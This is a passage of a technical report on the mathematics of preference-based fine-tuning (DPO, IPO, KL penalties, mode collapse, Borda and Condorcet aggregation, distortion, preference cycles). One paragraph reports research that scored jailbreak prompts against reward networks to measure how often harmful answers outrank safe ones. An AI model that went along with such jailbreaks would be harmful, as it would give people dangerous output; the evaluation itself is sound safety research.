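In standard RLHF, the reward network provides some protection against this concentration. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that such networks underfit unanimous data, so the reward differences stay finite. DPO has no separate reward network, so it lacks this protection. The researchers simulated three responses with one comparison per pair, in which the first response beat both others and the second beat the third. DPO learned to give only the first response at every β they tried. The simulated model had only three adjustable numbers, so the result confirms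 the mathematics but does not show how often the problem affects language models.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* attributes this concentration to the use of log odds. If q is the probability that a response beats a given alternative, then under the Bradley-Terry model the response's reward is the average of log(q/(1 − q)) over the alternatives, up to a constant. Raising q from 99% to 99.6% adds about as much reward as raising it from 50% to 73%. The paper proposes identity preference optimisation (IPO), which uses the average of q itself as the reward. Because this average lies between 0 and 1, tuning cannot change the odds between two responses by more than a factor of exp(1/β).

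If the alternatives come from the reference model, the average win probabilities of A, B and C are 0.42, 0.58 and 0.73. At β = 0.1, the tuned probabilities are 0.14, 0.35 and 0.51, so C has about half the probability instead of nearly all of it. Part of this difference comes simply from the narrower range of rewards, which has the same effect as a larger β. The bound matters most when preferences are unanimous. Suppose there are only two responses, equally likely under the reference model, and one always wins. Counting a response against itself as a tie, their average win probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, and the tuned model gives the winner with probability

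σ(1/(2β))

where σ is the logistic function, as before. This is 51% at β = 10, 62% at β = 1 and 99.3% at β = 0.1, while exact DPO would give 100% in all three cases.

IPO can also learn directly from comparisons, with the loss

( log(π(winner)/ref(winner)) − log(π(loser)/ref(loser)) − 1/(2β) )²

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two log ratios grows, whereas the IPO loss on a single comparison is lowest when the gap is 1/(2β) and rises beyond it. If one of two responses wins a share p of the comparisons, its wins and losses push the gap in opposite directions, and the average IPO loss is lowest at a gap of (2p − 1)/(2β). For a response that wins 80% of the time, this gap is 0.3/β. The gap still grows as β shrinks, so IPO restores the influence of β but doesn't prevent concentration when β is small.

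### Whether the penalty protects diversity

Korbak and colleagues argue that maximising reward without a KL penalty turns the model into a degenerate distribution. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the tilted distribution to prove that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimum does too. GX-Chen and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formula.

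The difference depends on β and on how collapse is defined. At β = 0.1, the tuned model gives response A with probability 0.0000057. This is positive, consistent with the proof, but a user would see A only about once in 175,000 answers. A more useful measure is the probability that two independently drawn responses differ, which is one minus the sum of the squared response probabilities.

| Model | Chance that two responses differ |
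|---|---|
| Reference model | 54% |
| β = 2 | 61% |
| β = 1 | 66% |
| β = 0.5 | 62% |
| β = 0.2 | 17% |
| β = 0.1 | 0.6% |
| No penalty | 0% |

Moderate tuning increases variety in this example because it takes probability from A, the most common response. Further tuning reduces variety by concentrating probability on C. The penalty prevents complete collapse, but almost no variety remains when β is small.

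### Measurements at different KL weights

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, measured the trade-off on problems with several correct solutions. These include colouring a graph, solving an equation by a sequence of steps, and choosing ingredients that meet nutritional limits. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution it represents, so a change of wording does not count as variety.

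They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion parameters, at six KL weights from 0.001 to 0.3. Each type of problem had 384 training problems and 128 separate test problems, and training lasted 3,072 updates with 16 sampled answers per update. They recorded how often at least one of eight answers was correct, and measured diversity as the chance that two correct answers to the same problem represented different solutions. Models trained with larger KL weights kept more diversity but solved fewer problems, on average over the three problem types for which the untrained model gave enough correct answers to measure diversity.

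The averages combine results that differ widely between types of problem. The researchers also tested replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and trains the model equally on all the stored examples.

| Problem type | Method | Diversity | At least one of eight correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing ingredients | KL weight 0.3 | 0.931 | 82.5% |
| Choosing ingredients | Replay | 0.557 | 79.7% |
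| Solving equations | KL weight 0.3 | 0.099 | 20.7% |
| Solving equations | Replay | 0.039 | 81.6% |

On the ingredient problems, the untrained model had a diversity of 0.91, so using the KL penalty to stay close to it worked well. The same penalty held back learning on the equations. At β = 0.3, the optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/0.3), or about 28. A problem that the reference model solves once in 1,000 attempts would then have a success rate of 2.7% per attempt, or about a 20% chance of being solved at least once in eight attempts.

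The loss of diversity at smaller KL weights is harder to explain with the formula. Every correct answer had the same reward, so at the exact optimum the diversity among correct answers would equal the untrained model's at any positive β. The ingredient result at β = 0.3 is close to this prediction, but training without a penalty reduced diversity on those problems to zero. In an idealised model of training, d'Aliberti and colleagues prove that equal rewards do not by themselves favour concentration. Concentration arises because the model learns from its own samples, where common solutions appear more often and so are reinforced more.

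*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* gives an equation for this feedback when there is no penalty. In an idealised learner that adjusts a separate score for each response, the log odds between responses i and j change at the rate

π(i) a(i) − π(j) a(j)

where a is a response's reward minus the current average reward. For the two correct answers that start at 30% and 2%, the average reward is 0.32 and a is 0.68 for both. The rate is 0.28 × 0.68, or 0.19, so the common answer pulls further ahead although the rewards are equal.

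The paper attributes this collapse to the expected-reward objective. But without a penalty, every mixture of the correct answers has the same expected reward, so the learning process determines which mixture the model reaches. A KL penalty favours the mixture that keeps the reference model's odds between those answers, though only weakly when β is small. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the frequency of that outcome among the current samples. On a set of causal puzzles with several valid solutions, this raised the share of solutions that the model found from 16% to 44%.

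Other experiments from 2026 used much smaller KL weights. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained Gemma 4 E4B to write database queries, with a KL weight of 0.005 that fell to 0.001 after 40 steps and to zero after 80. Entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.20 with this schedule and to 0.10 without a KL penalty, and accuracy was about 2% higher with the schedule. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) also found that a weight of 0.005 slowed the loss of entropy, in Qwen-based models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The rewards came from the model's own confidence and changed during training, so the training target was not the tilted distribution for a fixed reward.

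Some developers weaken the penalty to get more varied responses. According to *SAGE* (2026), this can help a model find more correct solutions over many attempts, but it often makes training unstable or lowers accuracy on the first attempt. *AGPO* (2026) found little benefit or harm with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. At KL weights of 0, 0.0005 and 0.001, the model solved 77.2%, 76.8% and 76.3% of MATH test problems on the first attempt, and 96.6%, 96.0% and 96.3% within 256 attempts. Even a weight of 0.001 allows the odds of a correct answer to rise by a factor of exp(1000), so the two positive weights have practically the same optimum.

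## The view that the learned reward is a vote count

A reward network gives each response one number, even if the annotators have different preferences. In the wine-stain example, C's 80% win rate over A leads to the same rewards whether every annotator chooses C 80% of the time or one in five always chooses A and the rest always choose C.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward network, such as who the annotator is. Their example is a chatbot that advises school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less often, which helps the majority slightly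 but badly hurts the pupils who need the money.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when annotators disagree, the reward fitted to their choices ranks responses by Borda score, a score used to count votes.

### Why fitted rewards follow Borda scores

The Borda score of a response is the number of times voters rank it above another response. A voter who ranks three responses gives two points to the first, one to the second and none to the third.

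Suppose annotators compare every pair equally often and the reward network can give each response any reward at all. Let p(y, y') be the share of comparisons in which y beats y'. The loss is then

L = −Σ p(y, y') log σ(r(y) − r(y'))

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses and σ is the logistic function. At the minimum, the derivative of L with respect to each reward r(y) is zero, which gives

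Σ σ(r(y) − r(y')) = Σ p(y, y')

with both sums over the responses y' other than y. The right side is the Borda score of y divided by the number of voters. The left side is the same total as the fitted rewards predict it. The fit may therefore be wrong about individual pairs, but it gets each response's total right.

It remains to show that a higher total means a higher reward. Define

F(t) = Σ σ(t − r(z))

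where z now runs over all responses, including y. A response's comparison with itself contributes σ(0), or 1/2, so F(r(y)) is the total for y plus 1/2. Every term of F increases with t, so F does too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a minimum exists. The penalty adds a multiple of t to F, but F still increases, so the ranking is the same. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation for the totals back to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to rate players in tournaments.

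If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, the Borda ranking is the order of the weights, so C, B and A stay in the same order. The theorem matters when no set of rewards can reproduce all the comparison rates.

### Five voters and three colours

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each alternative. But red has the highest Borda score, with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green.

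Solving the equations for the totals gives Bradley-Terry weights of 1.36 for red, 1 for blue and 0.29 for green. The fitted rates differ from the real ones on every pair.

| Comparison | Real rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Red beats green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue beats red | 60% | 42% |
| Blue beats green | 60% | 78% |

Each rate is wrong by 18 percentage points. The fit gives red too few wins over green, so it must give red extra wins over blue to match red's total.

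The table below gives the tuned probabilities when the reference model produces all available colours equally often. It also covers the case where nobody has thought of green.

| Colours compared | β | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue | 1 | 40% | 60% | – |
| Red and blue | 0.1 | 1.7% | 98.3% | – |
| All three | 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| All three | 0.1 | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0.00002% |

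When the comparisons include only red and blue, a model tuned at β = 0.1 nearly always answers blue. When green is added, it nearly always answers red, even though nobody's preference between red and blue has changed and the model almost never answers green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues object that the majority's favourite loses and that an irrelevant option affects the result. They propose replacing the Borda rule with one that selects a Condorcet winner whenever one exists.

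Identity preference optimisation, which uses the average win rate itself as the reward, also ranks red first. At β = 0.1 it would give red 65% and blue 33%, so it puts less probability on red but keeps the ranking.

There is a case for red, since nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda rule as favouring broadly acceptable responses over those with both strong support and strong opposition. Critics of the rule reply that this rewards blandness. A developer might reasonably want broad acceptability in an answer about a divisive political question but not in a poem.

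The Borda rule also gives annotators a reason to lie. If two of the three blue voters falsely rank green above red, the scores become 6 for blue, 5 for red and 4 for green, and blue wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators could influence a deployed model this way. But they would need to guess how others will vote, which is hard for someone who sees only a few pairs of responses.

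### Compromises between opposed tastes

Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who compare cups of coffee at random temperatures. One annotator likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. Each follows the Luce choice rule, and the dataset does not record who made each choice. A model fitted to these choices as if they came from one person learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

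A version with three temperatures shows how this happens. Suppose the first annotator would choose iced coffee 85% of the time, lukewarm 14% and hot 1%, and the second would choose hot 85% of the time, lukewarm 14% and iced 1%. The first picks iced over lukewarm in 86% of comparisons and the second in 7%. If each annotator makes half of the comparisons, iced coffee beats lukewarm 46% of the time, as does hot coffee, and iced and hot tie. The fitted weight of lukewarm coffee is therefore 1.16 times that of either alternative. With a uniform reference model, the tuned model gives lukewarm as its answer 37% of the time at β = 1 and 69% of the time at β = 0.1.

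A single annotator who liked both extremes would produce very different data. Averaging the two annotators' distributions gives 43% iced, 14% lukewarm and 43% hot. Someone who followed the Luce choice rule with those probabilities would pick iced over lukewarm 75% of the time. Lukewarm does well only because the data average the choices of two people, each of whom ranks it second and strongly prefers it to the other's favourite.

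Dumoulin and colleagues repeated the simulation with sentences. They added a second synthetic annotator, trained on short sentences of up to 20 tokens, to the one trained on long sentences. Both annotators chose by the length-corrected Luce rule. Dumoulin and colleagues then tuned a third model, trained on sentences of all lengths below 50 tokens, on 32,768 comparisons. When one of the two annotators, picked at random, judged each pair, the tuned model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator's own model did. When a single annotator with the average of the two distributions judged every pair, the tuned model mostly wrote either short or long sentences, as it should.

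The researchers also tried to separate the two annotators' preferences without knowing who had made which choice, and succeeded with the coffee but not with the sentences. Both simulations use annotators with opposite tastes along a single scale, where a middle option is the natural compromise. The simulations show that the problem can occur in a language model, but they don't measure how often real annotators cause it.

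Siththaranjan and colleagues found a related compromise in real data. They used a public dataset in which half of the comparisons were judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness. They trained one reward network on each half and a third on both. They tested the networks on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each network gave the harmful answer a higher reward than a safe one. The helpfulness network did this 52.4% of the time, the harmlessness network 3.7% and the combined network 25.1%.

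The compromise had some value, since the combined network matched annotators' helpfulness judgements 68.2% of the time, while the harmlessness network did no better than chance. Another version of the network predicted a spread of possible rewards for each response instead of a single number. Scoring responses by the low end of that spread reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4% and left agreement about helpfulness at 66.2%. This method penalised responses that scored well on one question and badly on the other, because their spread was wide.

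### How near-duplicates change the count

If the comparisons do not cover all pairs equally, a response's reward depends on its average win rate against the alternatives it was compared with. In the colour example, red has a higher reward than blue if green makes up more than a fifth of the responses drawn for comparison, and a lower reward if green makes up less.

Near-copies of a response change these shares. Suppose the sampled responses are four wordings of red, one of blue and one of green, and voters treat the four wordings as tied. Green is now only one response in six, and blue, which beats red, is compared with red more often. The extra copies of red therefore give blue a higher reward than red. Four copies of blue instead would also have put blue ahead.

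The effect on the tuned model can be large. Suppose the reference model still gives each colour a total probability of one third and divides red's share among its four wordings. At β = 0.1, blue's tuned probability rises from 4.5% to 68%. The tilted distribution does not keep an answer's total probability fixed here, because the extra wordings change the rewards.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each sampled response by the share of the space of possible responses that is closer to it than to any other sampled response. Responses in a crowded area divide that area's weight among them. Adding a near-copy of a response then has almost no effect on the fitted rewards, if annotators choose similar responses at similar rates.

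The method's result depends on which numerical measure of distance between texts the developer chooses. The method also still uses the Borda rule, so if red, blue and green occupy equal areas, the correction restores their equal weights and red wins again.

### Rewards that overrule a unanimous preference

If every voter ranks y above y', the Borda rule gives y the higher score, because each voter ranks y above y' and above everything they rank below y'. This guarantee assumes that the developer can set each response's reward separately. A real reward network uses the same parameters for all responses, so changing one reward changes others.

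In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) study the simplest reward of this kind, a weighted sum of the numbers used to describe each response. Each voter also judges responses by a weighted sum of these numbers, but with their own weights. Ge and colleagues prove that even with complete data, the best-fitting reward can rank a response below one that every voter likes less. The proof covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a wide range of other convex losses.

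For example, suppose two numbers describe each response. Two thirds of the voters want the sum of the two numbers to be high, and the other third want the first number to be low. Three responses have the values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The majority ranks them in that order and the minority in the reverse order, so the majority's choice wins each comparison two thirds of the time. The best-fitting rewards are 0.94, 0.47 and 0. Each reward is 0.47 times the response's first number, so the second number has no effect.

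If a response is added at (−0.01, 0.02), everyone prefers it to (0, 0), the majority because its sum is higher and the minority because its first number is lower. Its reward is still lower, because the reward depends only on the first number. Ge and colleagues add a near-copy of every response so that the new comparisons hardly change the fit. The large disagreements then determine the weights, and the small difference on which everyone agrees has almost no influence.

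The same case violates a second requirement, pairwise majority consistency, which requires the rewards to produce any ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair. The example of the five voters shows that a reward that can take any value for each response also violates this requirement. Fitting a linear reward to majority decisions instead of individual votes can satisfy it, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear method that uses only those decisions must sometimes contradict a unanimous preference. They designed a voting procedure that meets both requirements, but it replaces the usual training loss.

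Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that unanimity can still fail with more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with limits on their parameters. Their polynomial example needs more responses as the degree rises, from 8 at degree 2 to 112 at degree 10. These are existence proofs, so they don't establish how often unanimity fails with a large reward network.

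Hollender and Kraiczy treat written principles as the voters, for example one that favours the more helpful response and another that favours the less toxic one. A few principles will all agree on a comparison far more often than thousands of people will, so a reward that contradicts a unanimous vote is a more practical concern when the voters are principles.

The proposed remedy is to change the comparisons. A linear reward respects unanimity in an idealised setting where the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction. With the Bradley-Terry loss, this symmetry gives no direction more influence than another, so the fitted weights are proportional to the average of the voters' weights, after each voter's are scaled to length one. If every voter prefers one response to another, the fitted reward therefore ranks it higher too.

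In the case above, the weights become proportional to 0.14 and 0.47, and the response at (−0.01, 0.02) now has a higher reward than the one at (0, 0). But the new reward can still go against the majority. For example, two thirds of the voters would accept a fall of 0.5 in the second number for a rise of 1 in the first, but that change lowers the new reward. Real responses will not differ equally in all directions, although a developer could approximate this by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

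### When the majority's choice wins

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why reward fine-tuning works well in practice if it violates such basic requirements. They point out that usually only one annotator judges each pair. Every recorded win rate is then 0 or 1, and a response's total is the number of alternatives it beats. Ranking responses by that number is the Copeland rule. A response that beats all the others must come first, so the fitted reward selects the Condorcet winner whenever the data contain one.

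If several annotators judge each pair, the developer can get the same effect by replacing their votes with the majority's decision before fitting the reward. In the colour example, blue then has two wins, red one and green none, and the reward ranks them in that order. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers reduce votes this way and treat the minority's choices as noise.

With one annotator per pair, however, the theorem concerns the majority in the data, which may differ from the majority of people. Suppose that for each pair of colours, one of the five people is chosen at random to judge it. Red wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, blue wins both of its own 36% of the time, and the results form a cycle the remaining 24% of the time. Red is therefore more likely to come first, although blue is the majority's favourite. A reward network also tends to give similar responses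 similar rewards, so it may average many single judgements of similar pairs much as if several people had judged each pair, which would bring back the Borda rule.

Taking a majority vote over many annotators avoids the first problem, but it makes every comparison unanimous. In the wine-stain example, C would then beat A 100% of the time instead of 80%. As with any unanimous data, the tuned model would eventually give only C at any β unless something limited the rewards. A majority-consistent ranking can therefore leave the responses the minority prefers with almost no probability.

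### Whether average satisfaction suffers

Failing a voting requirement need not leave people worse off. Whether the five voters would be happier on average with red or blue depends on how much they care, which votes don't measure. Suppose the three blue voters value blue at 1, red at 0.1 and green at 0, while the two red voters value red at 0.2, green at 0.1 and blue at 0. Blue then averages 0.6 and red 0.14. With the same rankings, the three blue voters could instead value blue at 0.2, red at 0.1 and green at 0, while the two red voters value red at 1, green at 0.5 and blue at 0. Blue would then average 0.12 and red 0.46.

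Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always find the option with the highest average value from comparisons alone when such differences are hidden. They also show that the fitted reward does rank options by average value if people's deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, as they might if the disagreement were ordinary random error. This condition fails for the Pell Grant, where opinions vary far more than they do about most advice. The Borda rule in effect replaces each person's value for a response with its percentile among the available responses, so it gives little weight to an intense need.

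Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how large the loss can be. Each user gives every response a value u(y) between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses by a personal Bradley-Terry model:

P(user picks y over y') = σ(η(u(y) − u(y')))

Gölz and colleagues write η as β and call it the temperature of the comparison model. In this report, β is a different quantity, the weight of the KL penalty. A larger η means that users choose more decisively. The distortion of a training method is the highest achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible groups of users. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half of the average value they could have had.

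Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose that η = 10 and that 4.8% of users value one response at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining users value that response at 0 and all others at 0.01. The minority picks its favourite almost every time, and the majority rejects it only slightly more than half the time, so it wins exactly half of its comparisons, as does every other response. If each user gives a single comparison, no method can identify this response, even though its average value is 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095.

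In general, when each user gives one comparison and there are many responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) × (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η))

Without a KL penalty, reward fine-tuning always gives the response with the highest Borda score, and its distortion is at most the square of this number. The table gives both bounds for three values of η.

| Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | η | Minimum for any method | Upper bound for the Borda rule |
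|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 99.995% | 10 | 5.00 | 25.0 |

If users choose as inconsistently as in the first row, they lose at most a quarter of the achievable value under the Borda rule. The possible loss is much greater when users are decisive. Gölz and colleagues also prove that for large η the Borda rule's worst case is at least about η, twice the lowest worst case that any method can achieve.

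The KL penalty can make the distortion far worse. Gölz and colleagues compare each tuned model with the best model that is no further from the reference, and show that the distortion of reward fine-tuning can grow exponentially with η. Their example has three responses, a, b and c. Nearly all comparisons involve c, which the reference model almost never produces. Most users value c at 1, a at 1/η and b at 0, and a tiny minority values only b.

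With η = 10 and a minority of one user in 2,000, b beats c in 5.5 comparisons out of 10,000 and a beats c in 3.7. Because a and b are almost never compared directly, b receives the higher reward, although a's average value is 200 times b's. The reference model gives a and b about equally often and gives c too rarely for tuning to make c common, so tuning shifts the model's responses from a to b.

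The example is extreme. The fitted rewards of a and b differ by only 0.38, while c's is about 7.5 above b's. The tuned model can give b ten times as often as a, and c no more often than b, only if the reference model gives c a probability below about 10^−20, even though c must dominate the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their argument depends on this mismatch between the reference model and the comparisons, and they leave open what happens when the comparisons come from the reference model itself.

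Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address that question in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. Haghtalab is an author of both works. They analyse reward fine-tuning with extreme reward values cut off, and conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch, not from reward fine-tuning itself. Over a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion grows roughly as η × B, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference model. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion grows only in proportion to η, which is the best possible rate up to a constant factor.

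The reply treats the exponential bound as a warning about data collection. A developer avoids the mismatch by gathering comparisons of the reference model's own responses, but not by reusing comparisons of another model's responses. Tuning in several rounds can also create a mismatch if the reference model changes after each round and the comparisons stay the same. Even without a mismatch, the loss that grows in proportion to η remains, because a single comparison shows which response a user prefers but very little about how much it matters to them.

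## Whether the distribution is a consistent aggregate of the comparisons

Fine-tuning combines many people's choices into one set of probabilities, which can be consistent in four senses. The probabilities can agree with one another, agree with the comparisons, stay stable when the available responses change, or come out the same whether a developer pools people's choices or pools models tuned to separate groups. The tilted distribution is always consistent in the first sense, and in the other three only under certain conditions.

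### Agreement among the probabilities

At β = 1, the tuned odds in the wine-stain example are 1 for A against B, 1.5 for B against C and 2/3 for C against A. Their product is exactly 1. The same is true of any distribution, because each probability in the loop appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator:

[π(A)/π(B)] × [π(B)/π(C)] × [π(C)/π(A)] = 1

Any three positive numbers would pass this test, so passing it is not evidence about the annotators. Comparison rates can fail it, because people judge A against B, B against C and C against A separately, and the three results may be inconsistent.

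### Agreement with the comparisons

If the reference model gives every response the same probability and β = 1, the tuned odds equal the Bradley-Terry odds on every pair, which is preference matching. With another β, the odds match only if the reference probabilities happen to offset its effect. At β = 2, for example, they would have to be in the ratio 1 to √2 to 2. Otherwise, a developer has to correct for the reference model and β, as described earlier, to recover the four-to-one odds of C over A.

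This correction recovers the odds implied by the fitted reward, which may differ from the annotators' odds. In the earlier example of five people ranking colours, 60% prefer blue to red, but the corrected odds imply that 42% do.

Exact agreement is a strict requirement. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time. Each has odds of 1.5, so a Bradley-Terry reward predicts odds of 2.25 for A over C, or 69%. If A actually beats C 60% of the time, no such reward fits all three rates, even though the majorities rank A, B and C consistently. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) considers a weaker requirement, that the reward rank each pair as the majority does. It proves that, if there are no ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. Fitting may still return a different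 reward, as it does for the colours.

In the wine-stain example, the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right, but a perfect reward would still predict only 71% of choices if annotators compared all pairs equally often. Disagreement alone can therefore produce the accuracy of about 70% for learned rewards that Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* to suggest that the model fits people poorly.

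### Stability when responses come and go

With fixed rewards, adding or removing a response leaves the odds between the others unchanged. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model, refitting the rewards doesn't change these odds either. If B were removed, annotators would still choose C over A 80% of the time, and the fitted reward difference between C and A would still be log 4.

When the model does not hold, refitting can reverse a ranking, as it did when green was added to the colour comparisons. Standard reward fitting also fails Halpern and colleagues' formal version of this test for near-copies. In that version, a sufficiently close copy must receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it must barely change the reward of any existing response.

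The test matters even though developers seldom refit a reward just because someone has thought of another response. The responses that annotators compare are a sample, and a different sample could have led to a different ranking.

### Pooling people and pooling models

Suppose two groups of equal size compare responses A and B. The first group prefers B 90% of the time, and the second is evenly split. If a developer mixes their comparisons, B wins 70% of them, and the fitted odds for B are 2.33. If the developer instead fits a reward to each group, the reward differences between B and A are log 9 and 0, which average to log 3 and give odds of 3. The results differ because the first method averages win rates and the second averages reward differences, which are the logarithms of the odds.

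Averaging the rewards has the same effect as combining two tuned models. If both start from the same reference model and use the same β, then

π₁(y)^w × π₂(y)^(1−w) ∝ ref(y) exp( [w r₁(y) + (1−w) r₂(y)] / β )

where w is the weight of the first group. This is logarithmic pooling, which multiplies powers of the distributions and then normalises. The exponents sum to one, so the reference model counts only once. Multiplying the two models without these powers would count it twice. Logarithmic pooling also fits well with further tuning: tilting both models by a new reward and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling first and tilting afterwards.

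A third option is to keep both models and pick one at random for each response, which averages their probabilities. The table shows the probability of B under all three methods when the reference model produces A and B equally often.

| Method | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward fitted to all comparisons | 70% | 99.98% |
| Averaged rewards, or logarithmic pooling | 75% | 99.998% |
| Averaged probabilities | 70% | 75% |

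The methods can also disagree about which response is better. Suppose that, of three equally large groups, two choose A over B 75% of the time and the third chooses B 95% of the time. B wins 48% of the pooled comparisons, so a reward fitted to them favours A, but the average of the groups' rewards favours B by odds of 1.28 to 1.

Logarithmic pooling gives more influence to groups that choose decisively. If the first of the two original groups chose B 99.9% of the time, averaging the rewards would give odds of 32 to 1 in favour of B, and the odds would grow without limit as the group approached unanimity. Pooling the comparisons could not give odds above 3 to 1, because B would win at most 75% of them. The extra influence is reasonable if the decisive group cares more, but its members may just find the question easier.

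To average rewards, a developer must also know which choices came from which group. Halpern and colleagues report that one comparison from each annotator is not enough to recover the mix of types in the population, but that two are enough under some conditions on the structure of preferences.

### A symmetric cycle

Comparisons most clearly fail to fit a single reward when they form a cycle. Suppose annotators judge the three stain responses differently from before, so that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons. These rates can arise even if every annotator is rational, because they result when a third of the annotators rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B.

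The odds in each comparison are two to one, and their product around the loop is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Any reward requires a product of 1, because

exp(r(A) − r(B)) × exp(r(B) − r(C)) × exp(r(C) − r(A)) = exp(0)

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) state the same contradiction in logarithms in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. The log odds sum to 3 log 2, but reward differences around a loop must sum to zero.

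Each response wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so if annotators compare every pair equally often, all three responses have the same Borda score and the same fitted reward. The reward model therefore predicts a 50% win rate for every pair, although annotators favour one response by two to one in each. Equal rewards don't change the odds, so at every β the tuned model gives A, B and C the same probabilities as the reference model, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as it would if the annotators had no preferences.

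This result depends on how often each pair is compared. If both responses in each comparison come from the reference model, annotators compare A with B six times as often as B with C, and A with C twice as often as B with C. The best-fitting rewards are then 0 for A, −0.48 for B and 0.07 for C. At β = 0.1, the tuned probabilities are 0.750, 0.003 and 0.247. B almost disappears, although it has the same position in the cycle as A and C.

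Random variation has a similar effect. Maura-Rivero and colleagues point out that training on a cycle will probably leave one response with a slightly higher reward and push the model toward it for no good reason. With 100 comparisons of each pair, chance would typically separate two of the rewards by about 0.15. At β = 0.1, that gap multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by more than four.

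Removing a response from the cycle also changes the outcome. Without C, the refitted reward favours A over B by two to one. Without A, it favours B over C, and without B, it favours C over A.

A reward network may hide a cycle by failing to distinguish between responses. It describes each response with a list of numbers, and if A and C have the same list, they must receive the same reward, whatever annotators prefer. Dong and colleagues show that the avoidable part of the loss consists of the information lost by merging responses and the loss from forcing the remaining preferences onto one scale. A list that distinguishes more responses reduces the first component but can expose more cycles and so increase the second. In experiments with ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgements of chatbot answers, the first component fell and the second rose as the lists grew longer, and the total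 was often lowest at an intermediate length.

### How often cycles occur

With only three responses, cycles are fairly rare even if annotators rank at random. Three annotators produce a cycle only when their rankings are the three rotations of the same order, which happens in 12 of 216 combinations, or 5.6%. As the number of random annotators grows, the probability of a cycle approaches 8.8%. Liu and colleagues instead drew the population's shares of the six possible rankings at random and found cycles in about 6% of cases.

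Their main theorem is that, for a fixed panel of three or more annotators, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues misdescribe this as a result about a growing pool of annotators. The theorem covers random rankings and also a Luce ranking model, in which each annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to fixed weights, then a second from the remaining responses, and so on.

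In the Luce ranking model, adding annotators usually makes cycles less likely. In a large population that follows the Luce model, the comparison rates obey the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so there are no cycles when the weights differ. The cycles in the theorem arise because the panel is small. With weights of 1, 2 and 4 for A, B and C, three annotators produce a cycle 2.5% of the time, and this probability approaches zero as the panel grows.

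The theorem also assumes that the ratio between the largest and smallest weights stays bounded as responses are added. This is doubtful for language, because most possible texts are nonsense that nobody would choose. Even if a cycle exists among thousands of texts, it may not include any response that the model gives often.

*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The voters were metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and the candidates were models. A subject counted if any set of three metrics produced a cycle. The result shows that different criteria often conflict, but not that people's preferences between responses are cyclic.

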